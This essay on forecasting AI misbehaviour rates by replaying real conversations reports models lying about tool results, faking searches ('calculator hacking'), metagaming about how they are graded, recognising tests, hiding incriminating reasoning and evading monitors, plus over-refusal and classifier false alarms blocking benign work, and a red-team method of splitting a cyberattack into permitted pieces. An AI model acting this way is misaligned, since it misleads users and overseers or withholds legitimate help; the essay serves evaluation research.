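The researchers start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. In each one they pick a user message, keep everything up to and including it, and delete the rest. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, counts the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in the new model's real traffic.

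The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out enterprise customers, API and coding traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe ordinary consumer chat. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates, but after the model's release, because they had improved the method in the meantime. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

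A replayed sample contains roughly the same share of harmful requests as real traffic, so the forecast doesn't need a separate estimate of the base rate. But none of the study's 20 categories counts wrongly refused requests, and a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero for every kind of disallowed content. Researchers could measure wrongful refusals by running a grader for them on the same replies.

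### Replay compared with selected failures

Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the measured rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

Three of the six errors for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. None of the models failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use the rate rose 18-fold, fell by a factor of 2.5 and then rose 5.6-fold, though it was always so low that chance may explain part of these changes. Excluding these three cases, replay was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10.

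For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin flip. The result for all 27 changes, 20 correct against 16, is a better guide to what a developer could expect, because they can't know before release which rates will change a lot.

Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast the rates themselves. For Challenging Prompts, they fitted a line in each category relating the three earlier models' scores to their rates in real use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. The last three columns below are cases per 100,000 responses.

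| Content | GPT-5.4's failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from replay | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

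Replay was closer in six of the nine categories, including four of the six in the table. The difference in average accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the measured rates.

The raw failure rates on Challenging Prompts are a poor guide to which problems are common. GPT-5.4 failed the violence prompts more than twice as often as the sexual ones, but in use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence. The ratio of its failure rate on the test to its rate in use was about 60 for sexual content, 330 for harassment and 1,200 for violence, so no single correction factor would convert test rates into rates in use.

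Tests built from selected failures can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 failed none. But the failure rate in real use had barely fallen, and the forecast based on these prompts was 16 times too low. Perhaps training had fixed the known failures but not similar ones.

In five of the nine categories, a developer would have made a more accurate forecast by ignoring Challenging Prompts and assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

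### Where replay failed

Replay did not reliably beat that assumption either. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, on a measure that gives most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the largest changes and errors, again per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast from replay | GPT-5.4, measured |
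|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Replay predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Assuming that rates will stay the same works well when they change little, but it can never give a developer advance notice that a new model will be worse. Replay did predict that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

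The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, and the measured rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

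To find the cause of the forecast errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Users' requests were the same in the replay as in real use, so any large difference in the results had to come from the replay setup. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a mismatch in how they generated the replies, and say they have since fixed it.

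Sessions in which agents use many tools are harder to replay, because an agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and had a third model try to tell the real session from a simulated one. The third model mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time with a basic imitator. When the imitator could consult the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the error rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

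Replay also depends on the grader, which comparing forecasts with later measurements doesn't fully test. The same grader produces both numbers, so if it double-counts cases each time, the forecast will look accurate even though both numbers are wrong. Grader errors matter more when misbehaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would add 10 false cases per 100,000, about twice the measured rate for extremism. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but some of them detect deception from the model's written reasoning, and they would miss more of it if future models' reasoning no longer showed their intentions.

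### A version for outside researchers

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more, only slightly better than chance. For categories that involve misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users about tools, the grader normally reads the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. When the grader didn't have the reasoning, the average error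 in these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

A sample of 100,000 conversations is small for detecting rare misbehaviour. If a behaviour occurs on average once per 100,000 responses, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no example of it. Because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues don't know whether WildChat would predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

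Still, an outside researcher can use WildChat to estimate roughly how often ordinary users will encounter a problem, which a jailbreak benchmark can't provide. An estimate that is off by a factor of two or three is much better than treating a 17% failure rate on selected prompts as the rate in use.

### Harms too rare to replay

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one, and a developer would need to replay about 30 million for a 95% chance. If the service handled 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), the failure would happen about ten times daily.

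The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers assumed that it would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They could be confident of ten appearances only if the true rate was at least about 2.9 per 100,000, so a clean audit doesn't rule out anything rarer. The evidence that the audit works comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which it would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

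One remedy is to replay risky conversations more often and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose all the failures in the example occur in one type of conversation that makes up a thousandth of the traffic. The failure rate within that type is 1 in 10,000, so replaying a million such conversations would produce about 100 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. A harmful-only test could supply the failure rate for this calculation, though not the share of traffic, if its cases were a fair sample of the harmful requests in real traffic. Test writers usually aim for difficult cases instead, so their results can't be scaled down this way.

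Even this remedy fails for harms that no earlier conversation could have caused. Users of older models didn't ask for things those models couldn't do, and attackers used methods that suited those models' weaknesses. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model that it classes as having Critical cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems largely by itself. Conversations with weaker models would not have tested that capability. Developers therefore still need stress tests for rare and severe harms, rather than waiting for real cases to accumulate.

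### Tests that models can recognise

Stress tests also have a weakness, because models can often detect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as coming from a test or from real use. It correctly classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks. It misclassified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

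A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also checked its written reasoning. They looked for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor its work.

| Sign in GPT-5.2's reasoning | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| States that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
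| Metagaming | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

In replayed conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. This is a considerable advantage of replay, although the figures cover only ordinary chat with one model.

A model that recognises a test may behave better, or it may treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and misbehave more freely. To correct for this effect, a developer needs to know its direction and size, which awareness figures alone don't provide.

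cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped a specific choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness, so readers can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

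### How often Claude Fable 5's classifiers fire

A company can also provide some evidence about false alarms by publishing how often its safeguards fire in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one fires, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average.

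Most of the other launch evidence came from harmful requests. In one outside tester's evaluation, Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful cybersecurity requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak. Both results are compatible with any false-alarm rate.

By the formulas given earlier, though, the firing rate limits both the false-alarm rate and the precision if harmful sessions are rare. The table applies these limits to three assumed base rates. It also includes an assumed firing rate of 2%, because "less than 5%" is not an exact figure.

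| Assumed share of harmful sessions | False-alarm rate if 5% of sessions trigger | Highest possible precision | False-alarm rate if 2% trigger | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% to 5.1% | 20% | 1.0% to 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% to 5.0% | 2% | 1.9% to 2.0% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

If at most one session in 1,000 was harmful, then at least 95% of the alarms were false at either firing rate, even if the classifiers caught every harmful session. Anthropic may still have been right to use them. At a precision of 2%, firing is worthwhile if a missed harm is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic believes misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it made false alarms less disruptive by giving users an answer from another model instead of a refusal.

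The base rate depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) divides requests into clearly harmful ones, dual-use ones that could serve good or bad ends, a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, and clearly benign ones. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, and they also block the safety margin as a precaution. If dual-use requests count as harmful, the base rate could be far higher than the table assumes. If 4% of sessions were harmful and the classifiers fired on 5%, up to 80% of the alarms could be correct, though a vaccine researcher might call many of them false.

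The published figure also counts sessions, whereas Anthropic runs the classifiers on every user request. Suppose every session contains 20 requests and 5% of sessions trigger a classifier. The classifiers would fire on 0.25% of all requests if only one request triggered them in each affected session, and on 5% if every request in those sessions did. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figure whether the classifiers occasionally interrupt many people or constantly block a few.

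### Who received the false alarms

In *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026), The Register quoted a user of Anthropic's coding tool who reported that Fable 5 switched to the older model at the start of nearly every session, including one in which the user had typed only "hello!". Other customers reported false alarms when they wanted help with a security architect's résumé or with software for managing a laboratory that did no research.

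These complaints can't show how common false alarms were, because people whose sessions go well don't file bug reports. But a low firing rate across all sessions, even one below 5%, doesn't help users whose own rate is close to 100%.

Fallback rates also varied with the mix of questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI's rate of nearly 100% was for biology and cybersecurity questions alone. Both rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, since most ordinary sessions presumably involve neither subject.

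In August 2026, Anthropic said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

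Readers can use the 85% figure to estimate the precision of the original biology classifier. If the new version still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, the alarms that disappeared were all false by Anthropic's own standard, and at most about 15% of the original alarms were correct. If the new version misses some of those requests, the original precision could have been higher. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but gave no detection rates before and after the change. Without them, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones more accurately and how much came from flagging fewer requests overall.

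Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, still routes many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries to Opus models.

### Both errors in Anthropic's system cards

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now often include tests of both harmful and benign requests. For the Fable 5.1 card of September 2026, Anthropic used single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It tested the models both through its API without a system prompt and with the system prompt of its consumer website, claude.ai.

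| Model | API, harmful requests handled safely | API, benign requests refused | claude.ai, harmful requests handled safely | claude.ai, benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 is the best of the four models on benign requests and the worst on harmful ones. A benign-only test would have shown a tiny improvement over Fable 5, with over-refusal falling from 0.01% to 0%, but would have missed the rise in unsafe responses from 3.1% to 5.3%. Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code. The card for the original Fable 5 also reported very low over-refusal alongside some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

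The result for Fable 5.1 depends partly on the grading. Most of its shortfall compared with Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details to try to reduce harm. In one case it refused to name a dose to inject but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grader is deliberately strict and marked many such answers as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. Some public health workers would probably disagree with those grades.

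The system prompt on claude.ai reduced Fable 5.1's unsafe responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, but with it the model refused 0.34% of benign requests. The prompt moved Fable 5.1 from the worst model on harmful requests to nearly level with the best, so the claude.ai result is not a reliable guide for developers who build on the API without a system prompt.

None of these figures include the classifiers, because Anthropic ran the tests without its additional production safeguards. The original Fable 5 refused only 0.01% to 0.59% of the benign requests in the table, while its classifiers fired in up to 5% of sessions. The over-refusal rate therefore leaves out the product's main source of false alarms. The two rates can't simply be added, because one is measured per request and the other per session, and they cover different kinds of request.

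Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers separately, and they reached the maximum score on a set of harmful examples. They blocked much less defensive coding work, which they should allow, than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The defensive examples came from real traffic to earlier Claude models, which makes them a better sample of benign use than prompts written for a test.

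For a related test on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic took examples from traffic that its existing monitoring probes had picked out. This could cause verification bias, because harmful requests that the probes missed were never included in the test. If the classifiers tend to miss the same requests, their measured detection rate is too high.

Labelling each request separately can also hide harm. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks and never got a complete attack from that model alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows and didn't reveal the task's purpose. Four of these sessions led to a working attack after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Under that policy, the classifiers were right to let each piece through, so a test that scores requests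 individually would record no misses. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI plots both errors on one chart, with safe handling of harmful requests on one axis and helpfulness on legitimate requests on the other. Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning it improves on one measure without getting worse on the other. This is stronger evidence than a higher refusal rate, because extra caution alone would have made the model less helpful. But the safety tests again use deliberately difficult conversations, so the chart doesn't give error rates for ordinary use.

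OpenAI also used a version of replay for Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The comparison uses realistic work, and a drop this large would be important if it reflects how the model behaves.

Fewer flags could also mean the monitor misses more misbehaviour. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. If the flags depended on that reasoning, poorer detection may explain some of the drop. OpenAI could test this by planting known misbehaviour in the simulated tasks and measuring how often the monitor catches it for each model.

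Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the alignment results together with the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring.
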